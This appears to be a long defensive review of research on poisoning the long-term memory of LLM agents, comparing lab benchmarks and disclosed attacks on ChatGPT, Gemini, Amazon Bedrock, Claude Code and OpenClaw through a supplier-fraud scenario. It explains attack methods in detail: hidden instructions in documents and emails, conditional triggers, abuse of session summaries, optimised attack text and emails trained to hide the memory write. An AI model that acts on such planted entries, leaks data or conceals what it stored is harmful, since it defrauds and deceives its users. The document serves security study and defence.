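In the Claude-style harness, GPT-5.5 stored one false statement in 50 and Claude stored three, which is no real difference. In the GPT-style harness, Claude's rate rose to 56%, still well below GPT-5.5's 94%. Claude's resistance therefore comes partly from the software around the model and partly from the model itself. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that the model's part is due to safety training.

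The harnesses differ in ways that could plausibly matter. A GPT-style harness puts an uploaded document into the context window as raw text, without marking where it starts or what type of file it is. A Claude-style harness encloses the document in labelled tags, and a Gemini-style harness puts it in a structured record with the file's name and type. Clear boundaries around a supplier's document make a model more likely to recognise a request inside it as the supplier's. The Claude-style instructions also warn that stored memories may be malicious, whereas the GPT-style instructions only discourage saving trivial or sensitive facts.

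The swap changed all of this at once, along with the memory tool and the place where stored memories appear, so its effect can't be attributed to any single change. The attack also uses vocabulary that fits the GPT-style memory tool, which may have raised the rates in that column. The harnesses are reconstructions, with system prompts that Pulipaka and colleagues built largely from leaked copies. They shortened Claude's prompt to about a tenth of its length, but this made almost no difference in a check of 50 cases, with 31 successes for the short version and 32 for the full one.

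Even so, one model's result fell from 94% to 2% with no change to the model. A finance department that asks a vendor only which model its agent runs on therefore misses much of what determines the risk.

### When a planted entry takes effect

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues opened a new session without the hostile document, so that the attack could continue only through memory. They tested behaviour goals in a conversation of three to six turns, and agent-action goals in a job in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, with files, a user profile and a memory file. Half of the later requests were about the same subject as the planted entry, and half were unrelated.

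When a second model chose what to retrieve, retrieval rates for agent-action entries were 94% to 98% for related requests and 13% to 18% for unrelated ones.

The models' use of the entries followed the same pattern. Once an agent-action entry was in the context window, the six models acted on it in 60–89% of related tasks and 6–17% of unrelated ones. The abstract and results make clear that the 60–89% is the rate of use after retrieval, although the paper's introduction gives it as the rate at which later sessions retrieve the entries. Each model had only 100 tasks in each group, so the margins of error are around eight percentage points, and most of the models are too close together to rank.

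Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the difference to "contextual assimilation". When a planted entry resembles a normal preference or workflow rule, the model can follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked. An entry unrelated to the task is easier to ignore. This would also explain an odd result for data theft. Entries that would send data to outsiders were among the hardest to get written, but once in memory they had the highest use rate of any category. Every model carried out or attempted at least 44.4% of them across related and unrelated tasks combined. Uploading a finished file is an ordinary last step in office work, so a model that reads such an entry as an established habit may not treat it as suspicious.

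This is bad news for specialised agents. A general assistant moves between recipes, travel and spreadsheets, and a planted note about payments would be irrelevant to most of that. Almost everything the payments agent does concerns suppliers and payments. GPT-5.5's measured end-to-end rates for agent-action goals were 65.0% on related tasks and 2.0% on unrelated ones. If a tenth of an assistant's tasks were related to the entry, the average rate would be

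0.1 × 65.0% + 0.9 × 2.0% = 8.3%.

If four-fifths of an agent's tasks are related, the same calculation gives 52.4%. Both shares of related tasks are invented. In the experiment, "related" meant close to the particular entry, so a false note about Northfield might still be irrelevant to an invoice from another supplier.

How often a planted entry is retrieved also depends on the retrieval method. In another test, Pulipaka and colleagues used similarity search to return either the top 15 or the top 5 entries from a store of 40 to 60. For unrelated requests, the search returned planted behaviour entries 34–44% of the time in the top 15 and 3–6% of the time in the top 5. Picking 15 entries at random from a store of 50 would return a given entry 30% of the time, so the top-15 search was no better than chance at leaving the planted entry out. The search returned planted agent-action entries at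 least 98% of the time at both settings, even for unrelated requests.

That last figure probably overstates the risk to an accounts department. The harmless entries in the test store were user memories from an earlier benchmark, so when a request was about work, few of them may have matched it as well as a planted instruction about work did. The payments agent's store, by contrast, holds several thousand notes about suppliers. However, the attackers in the paper could reword their entries to match likely requests more closely without seeing the store.

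### From document to action

For the end-to-end rates in the first table, Pulipaka and colleagues followed the same entries from start to finish in five models, leaving out DeepSeek. When the second model chose what to retrieve, the attack achieved its goal on related requests in 41.0–73.9% of behaviour cases and 3.0–66.0% of agent-action cases. On unrelated requests, the rate did not exceed 1.0% for behaviour goals or 5.0% for agent-action goals in any model.

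For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and behaviour goals, multiplying the separate main rates for write, retrieval and use gives about 40%, but the coupled rate is 52.0%. One likely reason is that the coupled runs contained only entries that Claude had accepted, and it used 82.5% of those it retrieved, compared with 69% in the standard set. A model may well be more likely to act on a statement that it found credible enough to store. Claude's end-to-end rate for related agent-action goals is based on very little data, because the model stored only three of 100 entries and acted on all three.

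Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that, with similarity search, the attack on Gemini would succeed in 27.5% of unrelated agent-action cases. This estimate is less reliable than the paper's other end-to-end figures because they did not measure use under similarity search and instead took the use rate from the runs in which the second model chose what to retrieve. In those runs, the second model retrieved only about 12 of the planted entries for Gemini, and Gemini acted on five. An entry that the second model judges relevant is also presumably more likely to influence the answer than one returned by similarity search. When they loaded every memory into the context window and measured use directly, the end-to-end rate was 7.0%, which seems closer to the truth.

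The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of four assistants. It planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini. For each assistant, the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, and only six of the 25 for Claude had agent-action goals, so the equal results do not show that Claude is as exposed as ChatGPT. The test shows that the laboratory imitation of these products was fairly faithful, at least for successful attacks, but it does not measure how often a new attack would succeed. Gemini's result is also hard to interpret because the assistant sometimes reported saving a memory that the researchers could not then find.

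### The same model in two agents

Dash and colleagues tested complete agents with their benchmark, MPBench. It has 3,240 cases across the six attack types in their analysis, with 240 for hostile skills and 600 for each of the others. The tasks cover email, files, web browsing, calendars, Slack, scripts and skills. In each case, the agent does a task that exposes it to the attack, and the researchers then inspect its memory. Next, they ask a related question in a new session and examine what the agent says or does.

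OpenClaw and HERMES both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. Unlike OpenClaw, HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, writes its own skills. In the table, "affected later" is the share of written entries that changed what the agent did in the later session.

| Attack type | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: affected later | HERMES: written | HERMES: affected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
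| Explicit instruction to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Instruction conditional on a user's reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Hostile step in a skill | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

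Each agent's second percentage counts only entries that the agent actually wrote, so multiplying the two percentages in a row gives the share of all attempts that changed an action or answer in the later session. Averaged over the attack types, that share was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, although both agents ran the same model.

HERMES's rules for writing to memory explain part of the difference. Its standing policy on what to remember is much more permissive than OpenClaw's, and a hostile document can easily trigger compaction because the threshold is only 2,200 characters, less than about a page of text. The effect is greatest for plausible false facts, the type closest to the Northfield note, because these attacks depend on the agent deciding for itself that a statement is worth keeping, and HERMES decides this about most statements. It stored plausible false facts nearly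 eight times as often as OpenClaw.

The other difference is how the agents load memories. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a hostile entry is present whether or not the agent looks for it. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. This difference had a clear effect on instructions conditional on a user's reply. The two agents stored these at fairly similar rates, but the stored entries affected 92.76% of later sessions on HERMES and 13.79% on OpenClaw.

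OpenClaw's low figures could have several causes, because the later-session score combines retrieval and use. If an entry had no effect, the agent might not have searched its memory, the search might have missed the entry, or the model might have read it and ignored it. Pulipaka and colleagues found high use rates, which suggest that OpenClaw often did not retrieve the entry, but their study tested other models. The cause matters to a company because an agent that is safer only because it seldom searches its memory will lose that protection if someone improves the search.

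The papers also differ on how OpenClaw works. Pulipaka and colleagues list it among products that load all memories into the context window. Dash and colleagues describe HERMES that way, but not OpenClaw. Different versions or configurations might explain this. Anyone running OpenClaw would need to check what their installation loads before assuming the lower rates apply.

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which read and write memory more freely, in order to do better on long tasks, are easier to poison. Their results fit that claim, but they compared only two agents, which also differ in other ways. Pulipaka and colleagues, who also kept the model fixed, found large differences between set-ups when they swapped the harness, which further supports the claim.

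### How far the rates carry over

MPBench partly simulated how hostile text reaches an agent. For email, Slack and web tasks, it placed the text next to the user's question as a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. The label may have made the attacks less successful than they would be in a real inbox. But the agent always received the text, whereas a real agent might never open the document. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

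The results may also depend on the use of a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran their attack on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, the model stored nothing on their 125 development examples. If GPT-OSS-120B shares some of that resistance to direct requests, that would help explain why explicit instructions had the lowest write rate of any attack type on HERMES. Agents running on a more compliant model might then store more of these instructions. Dash and colleagues also had a model generate their attack cases from templates and did not optimise them, so a determined attacker could probably do better, as the jump from 3.0% to 99.4% on GPT-5.4 suggests.

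Both papers use a language model to judge success, which is unavoidable with thousands of free-text results. Pulipaka and colleagues report that their judge matched people's verdicts in 97.5% of agent-action cases. Agreement was weaker for behaviour goals, with a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also counted a slight influence on the conversation as use. For GPT-5.4, 42 of 200 conversations showed some influence and 32 showed strong influence. Dash and colleagues report that a manual check of a random sample agreed with their judge, but they give no figure.

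Pulipaka and colleagues counted an attempted action as an agent-action success even if the agent did not complete it. A payments agent that tried to pay a fraudster's account would count, even if the payment system blocked the transfer. The use rates therefore measure how often the model is misled, and a company's losses would also depend on its other controls.

The tests could underestimate how often attacks would succeed against an agent in long service. Each attack by Pulipaka and colleagues involved one document in one session, but a supplier can send the same false statement every month, and they expect repeated exposure to make attacks more successful. The tests could also overestimate the success rate where someone reviews, corrects or deletes memories between sessions, as a careful finance team might, because they did not include this step.

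Both papers test models that are now dated. Pulipaka and colleagues published in May 2026 and Dash and colleagues in June, and developers have released newer models since. These may be better at recognising a request hidden in a document, but that would help less against a plausible false fact, which HERMES stored in 64.50% of cases without any request.

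## Laboratory tests across many sessions and memory designs

The attacks described so far had one session to store a false statement and usually one more to use it. A payments agent that starts a session every working day runs about 250 a year. In that time, its memory software may reword a planted note, merge it with others or bury it under newer ones. Five papers from 2026 test how much of an attack survives these changes.

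### When the software rewrites what it stores

Many memory systems extract whatever looks like a fact, reword it and drop the rest. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this processing alone stops some older attacks. They built agents for personal, medical and financial questions and gave each one 2,000 harmless memories. They ran each attack on a store that keeps text verbatim and on three systems that extract and rewrite it: A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. The table shows how often the personal agent gave the attacker's answer when a question contained the attack's trigger.

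| Attack | Verbatim store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

AgentPoison's trigger is unrelated to the false claim, so an extraction model may discard the trigger as noise, store it in a separate entry, or rephrase it so that later questions no longer match. Wang and colleagues designed their own attack with a trigger that reads like a name and belongs in the same statement as the claim, which removed most of the protection that extraction provided. AgentPoison was at some disadvantage because the researchers had to adapt it to an attacker who can only talk to the agent.

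The attacker in these tests talks to the agent directly, which a supplier normally can't do. Wang and colleagues argue that an assistant shared by everyone in a workplace chat channel would make this possible. Someone must also submit the trigger later. This is easier in accounts payable, where a fraudster who wrote in March could put the trigger in April's invoice.

Routine upkeep of the memory did little to remove the planted entry. After 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the software consolidated, updated or forgot entries, the attack still worked 90–95% of the time. Consolidation harmed the ordinary memories more than the planted entry. Between 10 and 40 rounds, the agent's accuracy on normal questions fell from 93% to 81%, while the attack's success rate fell from 96% to 92%.

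Which component wrote to memory had a larger effect. On HERMES, where the main model selects what to keep, Claude Opus 4.6 stored the attacker's content in 20% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 12%. When separate memory software did the writing and Claude only answered questions, the content was stored in 92% of attempts and the attack succeeded in 88%. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a separate manager usually lowered the write rate, but their manager never saw the hostile document. In this test, the memory software read the attacker's words as part of the conversation. A separate manager therefore seems to help only when it doesn't read the hostile text.

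### Emails that become notes

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attacker whose position is much closer to the Northfield fraudster's. Their office assistant reads emails and calendar invitations, and the attacker can do nothing except send it one of these. Each agent processed a simulated working week of ordinary messages, then the hostile message, then a normal request from its user. The researchers ran 16 scenarios five times each, on five memory designs and four models. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. The Northfield fraud works the same way, with a bank account in place of the email address.

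The agents stored the hostile content in about 98% of attempts, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time on average. The high storage rate is unsurprising because most of these designs save nearly everything they receive. The models were fairly small, such as GPT-5.4 mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama, and stronger ones might resist more often.

ExpeL was the most resistant design overall, with 28–63% depending on the model. It stores records of past jobs and presents them as examples, so the model has less reason to treat a stored claim as fact. But a standard prompt injection succeeded 92% of the time on ExpeL and almost never on most of the other designs, so a company that chose ExpeL for its resistance to poisoned notes would make its agent easier to hijack by prompt injection. The 42% for the MemoryOS design running on Llama is not a good reason to choose it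 either, because that combination often failed to carry out the user's request at all.

### Attacks tuned from writing to use

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested the email attack, in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, and found it much weaker. Agents stored its content in 41.8% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 32.0%. These agents held 1,000 harmless memories, including the correct answer to the question under attack, and the hostile text arrived alongside other items in a tool result. The agents in the earlier test had one week of memories. Only one memory design, Mem0, appears in both papers. These differences probably explain the gap between 60% in the earlier test and 32% in this one. The larger store is more realistic for an agent that has been in use for a long time.

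Zang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are less effective because their parts work against each other. Across four such attacks, rewording the hostile text to make it easier to retrieve lowered the write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. Rewriting during storage then lowered the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

Their own attack, PipePoison, treats the whole path as one problem. The attacker runs copies of likely agent systems and scores a draft between 0 and 1 for writing (w), retrieval (r) and use (u). Each stage then has a loss:

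- writing: 1 − w
- retrieval: w(1 − r)
- use: wr(1 − u)

The losses at each stage add up to the total failure rate, 1 − wru. With the rates from the earlier example of 100 false statements (50%, 80% and 50%), the losses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, so the largest loss is at the writing stage. The attacker revises the draft to reduce the largest loss and tests it again.

Across 12 combinations of memory system and agent framework, agents stored the attack's content in 76.1% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 73.4%. The best earlier attack succeeded in 54.3%. Once the content was in memory in the intended form, the attack nearly always succeeded, so defenders can gain the most against attacks like this by stopping the content from being stored.

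A real attacker may not know what software the company uses. Zang and colleagues therefore tuned the attack on three systems at once and tested it, unchanged, on others. It succeeded in 63–64% of cases when both the memory system and the framework were new, and in 58–64% when the models differed as well. In that last test, the rate on the systems used for tuning was 71–73%. Keeping the choice of vendor secret would evidently not protect the payments agent much, although the researchers tested only open-source frameworks and memory systems, not the closed products that many companies buy.

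Too much tuning made the attack less effective on other systems. When the researchers required a higher score before they stopped tuning, success rose to 91% on the known system but fell to 46–58% on others. An agent that retrieved only its single best-matching memory followed the attacker in 34–39% of cases, compared with 67–73% when it retrieved five. However, an agent that retrieves fewer memories may miss a legitimate rule, such as the treasury's quarter-end freeze.

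### Waiting through a hundred sessions

Some attackers want information that the user hasn't revealed yet, so the planted entry has to stay in memory until the user reveals it. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an email assistant. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant reads and remembers. In a later session the user mentions something private about finances, health, tax, legal matters or identity, and the attack succeeds if the assistant emails it to the attacker. The attacker can't see or edit the memory but is assumed, as a worst case, to know the assistant's instructions, tools and memory design. The researchers used an automated search to adapt the email to each memory design.

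These are the success rates after 100 harmless sessions, without the defences the paper tests. GPT-5 received the emails tuned for GPT-5 mini.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of memories, always shown | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Full history in the context window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
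| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% result came from a design with no separate memory store. The software keeps the whole conversation history in the context window and cuts the oldest text when the window is full. The attack could work after 100 sessions only because the relevant text was still in the window. A payments agent that reads hundreds of emails would fill the window much sooner, and the hostile email would be cut along with everything else from that time.

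Each rate for Gemini and GPT-5 mini rests on 20 test cases, four for each topic, so one case changes it by five percentage points. The order of the harmless sessions mattered much more. When Piet and colleagues shuffled them 20 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for the search design and 33 for the full history. With the full history, 14 of the 20 orders gave a rate of 100% and the other six gave much lower rates. The rates in the table show that a planted entry can survive a hundred sessions, but they are poor predictions for any particular user.

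GPT-5's results also show that attacks do not always transfer. On Mem0, the success rate fell from 85% on GPT-5 mini to zero on GPT-5. Piet and colleagues had tuned those emails for one model, whereas Zang and colleagues tuned theirs for several systems together, which may explain why theirs transferred better.

### One hostile result in a series of tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, the agent keeps working after it reads the hostile text, and each new task can change its memory again. The benchmark has 155 runs of 3 to 60 sessions, built from tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Every session is one task. Changes to the mailbox or the bank account carry over to the next task, and the software passes a record of each session to memory when it ends. In the notation used earlier, with τₜ for the trajectory of session t,

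Mₜ = W(τₜ, Mₜ₋₁),

where W now returns the whole updated store.

The attacker's text enters once, at the end of a tool result, normally in the first session. If the agent acts on it later, the attacker's action becomes part of τₜ, which the software may save as a new memory. In the Northfield case, the false March note lists the new account as verified. After the April payment, the store may also hold a true record of a completed payment to that account, which makes the false note look more credible.

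Such descendants were common. When the researchers optimised the hostile text separately for each memory system, an average of 50% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one entry created or altered after the original exposure. Across the five systems, this share ranged from 37% (Graphiti) to 63% (A-Mem). With simpler text, the average was 28%. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves, so these entries aren't just the software recopying its own notes. They would remain if an administrator deleted only the original note.

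The next table shows the share of later tasks in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted. The first two result columns come from runs in a single area of work, with the optimised text. In the "mixed" columns, tasks from all four areas alternate, and in the last of these the agent also starts with the memory of about 48 earlier conversations.

| Memory system | What it returns to the agent | Text in first session | Text at midpoint | Mixed tasks | Mixed, with earlier history |
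|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | Linked notes on whole sessions | 44.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | Facts about how people and things are related | 9.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | A core block that is always shown, plus search results | 46.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 21.0% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts and the sessions they came from | 29.8% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

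Graphiti resisted attacks best in single-area runs, both here and with three other models, where its attack success rate was at most 3.1%. It also completed 81% of the ordinary tasks with Luna, more than any other system, so its resistance wasn't merely a result of doing less. It stored the hostile text in every optimised run, but its search returns short facts about relations and often leaves out the stored session that contains the attacker's instruction.

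That protection may not extend to the Northfield fraud, because Graphiti extracts and returns relations such as "Northfield's account number is X". The benchmark's attacks instead tried to make the agent do something, such as send a message or a small transfer. Although the success rate per task was low, the attack succeeded on at least one task in 30% of the optimised runs.

Letta's result depended almost entirely on when the hostile text arrived. It did worst of all when its memory was empty, because anything that enters the core block appears in every later session. When the memory had already filled with earlier conversations, the text had no effect on any later task. *MemoryDojo* suggests that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to the core block. If so, a company using it should be most careful about what the agent reads in its first days of service. However, the earlier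 conversations in this test were general chat, and a memory full of supplier notes might be less effective at keeping out another supplier note.

The low figures for mixed tasks understate the risk to a specialised agent, because most of those tasks had nothing to do with the attacker's aim. The rates ranged from 10.9% for Graphiti to 38.1% for Letta within the targeted area, and from zero to 6.4% outside it. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared related and unrelated requests.

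In the mixed runs, the hostile text also had less influence after 31 or more sessions than in the first ten for every system except Letta, where it stayed at about 15%. At one session per working day, 31 sessions take about six weeks, roughly as long as the Northfield fraudster waited. The exposure sum assumed that an entry keeps its full effect for 125 days, so it may overstate the exposure for systems like these unless the attacker writes again.

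Piet and colleagues saw no steady decline over 100 sessions. Their harmless sessions were ordinary conversations, and the planted entry was tuned to a particular private topic, so few other memories would have matched that topic better. In *MemoryDojo*, each completed task adds a record that may resemble the next request. Competition from similar memories therefore seems to weaken a planted entry more than the passage of time does. Zang and colleagues likewise found that a larger store of harmless memories lowered the success rate, though the rate was still 59–69% with 3,000 of them.

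### Comparing the results

| Study | Where the hostile content enters | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Conversation with the agent | Questions containing the trigger that get the attacker's answer | 77–95% on three systems that rewrite |
| Torres and colleagues | Email or calendar invitation | Later requests in which the memory changes behaviour | About 60% on average |
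| Zang and colleagues | Tool result | Attempts that succeed from writing to use | 73.4% on known systems, 58–64% with new software and models |
| Piet and colleagues | Email | Test cases in which private data reaches the attacker | 80–100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15–85% on GPT-5 mini |
| *MemoryDojo* | Tool result in the first session | All later tasks in which the agent serves the attacker | 9–46% in one area of work, 0–5% with mixed tasks and earlier history |

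Mem0 appears in all five studies, and its results show that the percentages are barely comparable across rows. The attack rate on Mem0 is 91–95% for Wang and colleagues, 80–85% for the two models that Piet and colleagues attacked directly, 73–75% for Zang and colleagues on known systems, and between 2.6% and 25.0% in *MemoryDojo*. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted. Wang and colleagues, and Piet and colleagues, tested only moments chosen to trigger the attack, while *MemoryDojo* counts every later task, including many to which the planted entry did not apply. If *MemoryDojo* instead counted runs with at least one affected task, Mem0's 21.0% would become 39.8%.

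That is still far below the others, and nobody has separated the possible causes of the remaining gap. The studies used different models, different amounts of harmless memory and attackers with different knowledge of the system. Torres and colleagues also describe activation as measured after retrieval, so their 60% may leave out attempts in which the agent never retrieved the entry. If it does, the rate for all attempts would be lower.

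Comparing memory systems within one study is safer than comparing them across studies, since the model and the tasks stay the same. But *MemoryDojo* tested its systems with different retrieval limits, from five notes for A-Mem to 20 facts for Mem0, so a company that changed those limits could get a different ranking.

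## Attacks shown on released products and found in use

Most of the laboratory tests ran on agents that researchers had built or simulated. Since 2024, security researchers have also planted memories in released products and told the vendors how they did it. Each demonstration proves that outside text could influence a later action in one version of one product. It is no evidence of whether criminals use the attack, and it is poor evidence of how often the attack works, because researchers usually publish the successful attempt without counting the failures.

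### ChatGPT, 2024

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could use prompt injection to make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

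In June he sent a second report with a working demonstration of spyware. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the steps. A user asked ChatGPT to read an untrusted website or document, and text in it made ChatGPT save an instruction to pass on future messages. In every later conversation, the macOS app loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the user's words and ChatGPT's replies.

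The leak through images was older than the memory feature. Rehberger had reported it in April 2023, and OpenAI added a partial fix that December, but only to the web version. The iPhone app still had the flaw, and so did the macOS and Android apps when they came out in 2024. Before the memory feature, an attacker had to inject the instruction in each conversation. With memory, one visit to a website was enough to leak all the conversations that followed.

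OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, about three months after the second report. The fix blocked the images but did not stop a website from making ChatGPT save a memory, and Rehberger advised users to check their stored memories regularly. Such a fix would not stop the Northfield fraud, because no data has to leave the company and the harm comes from the agent having wrong information about a bank account.

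Rehberger also says that his original attack text stopped working in July and that he had to find a replacement for the demonstration. Anyone who tested ChatGPT with the original text that month would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

### Gemini, 2025

Google's Gemini had some protection against this because it generally avoided calling sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it processed untrusted content. Rehberger got past that protection and planted a false memory by using an instruction conditional on the user's reply, a kind of attack that Dash and colleagues later tested. He reported it to Google in December 2024 and published it in February 2025 in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* on Embrace The Red.

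In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Gemini summarised it and offered to share more. When the user accepted, Gemini saved several false facts about the user, including that he was 102 years old and thought the Earth was flat. When later asked the user's age, Gemini relied on the false memory.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, though it left open whether the product team would fix the problem. The rating is partly justified, because only paying subscribers had the feature, the attack required the user to continue the conversation, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts whenever it used the memory tool. But a low rating is harder to justify when the false memory is a bank account rather than the user's age, and the notice helps only a user who is looking at the screen.

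An earlier attack had also made Gemini follow an outsider's instruction after an ordinary reply, in that case to leak data. Techzine reports that Google responded by restricting how Gemini displayed links and took no further steps on the underlying problem. Like OpenAI's fix, this blocked the route for leaking data but did not keep outsiders' instructions from reaching the assistant.

Other researchers then extended the work on Gemini by demonstrating 14 attack scenarios on its web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant, according to the study's abstract, which Schneier on Security reproduces in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025). The attacks arrived through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and one of the five classes of threat was permanent memory poisoning. Suppliers also reach the payments agent through email and shared documents.

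### Amazon Bedrock, 2025 and 2026

Amazon's Bedrock Agents service lets companies build their own agents, so its safety depends partly on the settings each company chooses. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on the service's memory in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The team built a travel chatbot that could book and cancel trips and read websites. The team kept Amazon's standard prompts, gave each user a separate memory, and left off Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for harmful input.

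The attack used compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation at the end of a Bedrock session and the harness puts the summary among the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days. In the test, the attacker persuaded a user to give the chatbot the address of a web page that listed American national parks and their nearest airports and also contained hidden text. The hidden text was aimed at the later summary, so the chatbot answered the user's question normally. The summarising model then included the attacker's instruction in the summary, and in a later session the chatbot used its own web tool to send the conversation history to the attacker.

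A reviewer who read the whole visible conversation would have found nothing wrong. Nor would a reviewer find anything wrong in the conversation of a payments agent that read a poisoned supplier pack in the morning, answered every question about it correctly, and summarized the session that night.

Amazon welcomed the research but said customers can easily mitigate the problem by turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agreed that the platform itself had no vulnerability and attributed the problem to prompt injection in general. Guardrails was off throughout the demonstration, so the results don't test Amazon's claim. They do show the risk to customers who turn on memory without adding protection.

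In April 2026, Unit 42 described a different weakness in AgentCore, Amazon's newer platform for agents. A starter toolkit automatically created permissions that were far too broad. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* explains that any agent with those permissions could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same company account. An attacker who took over the travel-expense agent could write directly to the payments agent's memory, without persuading any model to store anything. Amazon responded that nobody should use the automatic permissions in a production system. The remedy is ordinary access control, which security teams already know how to do, but someone has to check what the toolkit created.

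### MemoryTrap on Claude Code, 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It keeps notes on each project in memory files on the user's computer. In the version that Cisco tested, it loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, so the model gave them the same authority as its basic instructions.

The attack began when a developer downloaded a software project and asked Claude Code to set it up. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, the developer approved, and a script in one of them ran during installation. Such scripts are a normal feature of the package system and a well-known way to deliver malware. This one made changes that survived restarts. It overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer, changed a global setting so that the attacker's text entered the context window before each of the user's requests, and kept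 automatic memory on even for users who had turned it off.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction in Claude Code's memory to begin every reply with a set phrase, and it did so each time. They then planted false rules about security and asked where to store the key to an outside service. The agent recommended putting the key in a source file the developer would share with others, advised against the safer methods, and gave no warning. A developer who followed that advice would create a security hole that cleaning up the memory would not fix.

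Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer enter the system prompt. In an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, Idan Habler of Cisco described the attack as disclosed and remediated. The co-lead of OWASP's ASI06 entry, who took part in the research, called the change the right one for the attack path Cisco had found and asked how many other tools still trust their memory files the same way.

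The fix reduces how much authority a planted note has, but a script can still plant one, which Anthropic allows by design. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. OpenClaw's maintainers take a similar position on attacks through documents. Anthropic's argument is stronger because the MemoryTrap victim had already run the attacker's program, which could have stolen files directly, whereas the fraudster in the Northfield case only sends an email.

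MemoryTrap therefore extends the attacker's reach less than the ChatGPT or Bedrock attacks do. It mainly shows how much depends on where the harness puts a memory.

### MemGhost on OpenClaw, 2026

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, often with access to real email and payment accounts. Failure First, a website that summarises safety research, reports an evaluation of a live OpenClaw agent by researchers at UC Santa Cruz and elsewhere. Attacks succeeded in 24.6% of attempts against the unaltered agent and in 64–74% once the researchers had poisoned any one part of its stored state. These figures measure the effect of poisoned state but don't show how an outsider would poison it.

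*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that step with an attack called MemGhost. The attacker knows the victim's email address and sends one message, but can't see the agent's reaction, try again, or know which model the agent uses. An attempt counts as a full success only if the agent stores the false memory, gives no sign of this in its visible reply, and acts differently in a later session because of it.

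Unlike the measures in the earlier laboratory tests, this one takes concealment into account. A user who reads "I've noted your supplier's new account number" can object straight away.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write the emails, using a simulated agent with its own inbox and memory files as the target. The simulation scored each draft on how well the agent stored the false memory and how little its reply revealed. A memory stored in a file that the agent loads at every session counted five times as much as one stored in notes it has to search. After training, the model could write an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

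The researchers then tested the emails on real agent software connected to a working mail server, placing each hostile email among harmless ones. They had 108 cases, covering risks such as financial loss and danger to health, and kept 56 out of the training. A timer started the agent in background runs, while a user asked it to check the mail in foreground runs. The Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's software kit for Claude Code, and the other models ran in OpenClaw.

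| Model | Stored, background | Full success, background | Stored, foreground | Full success, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
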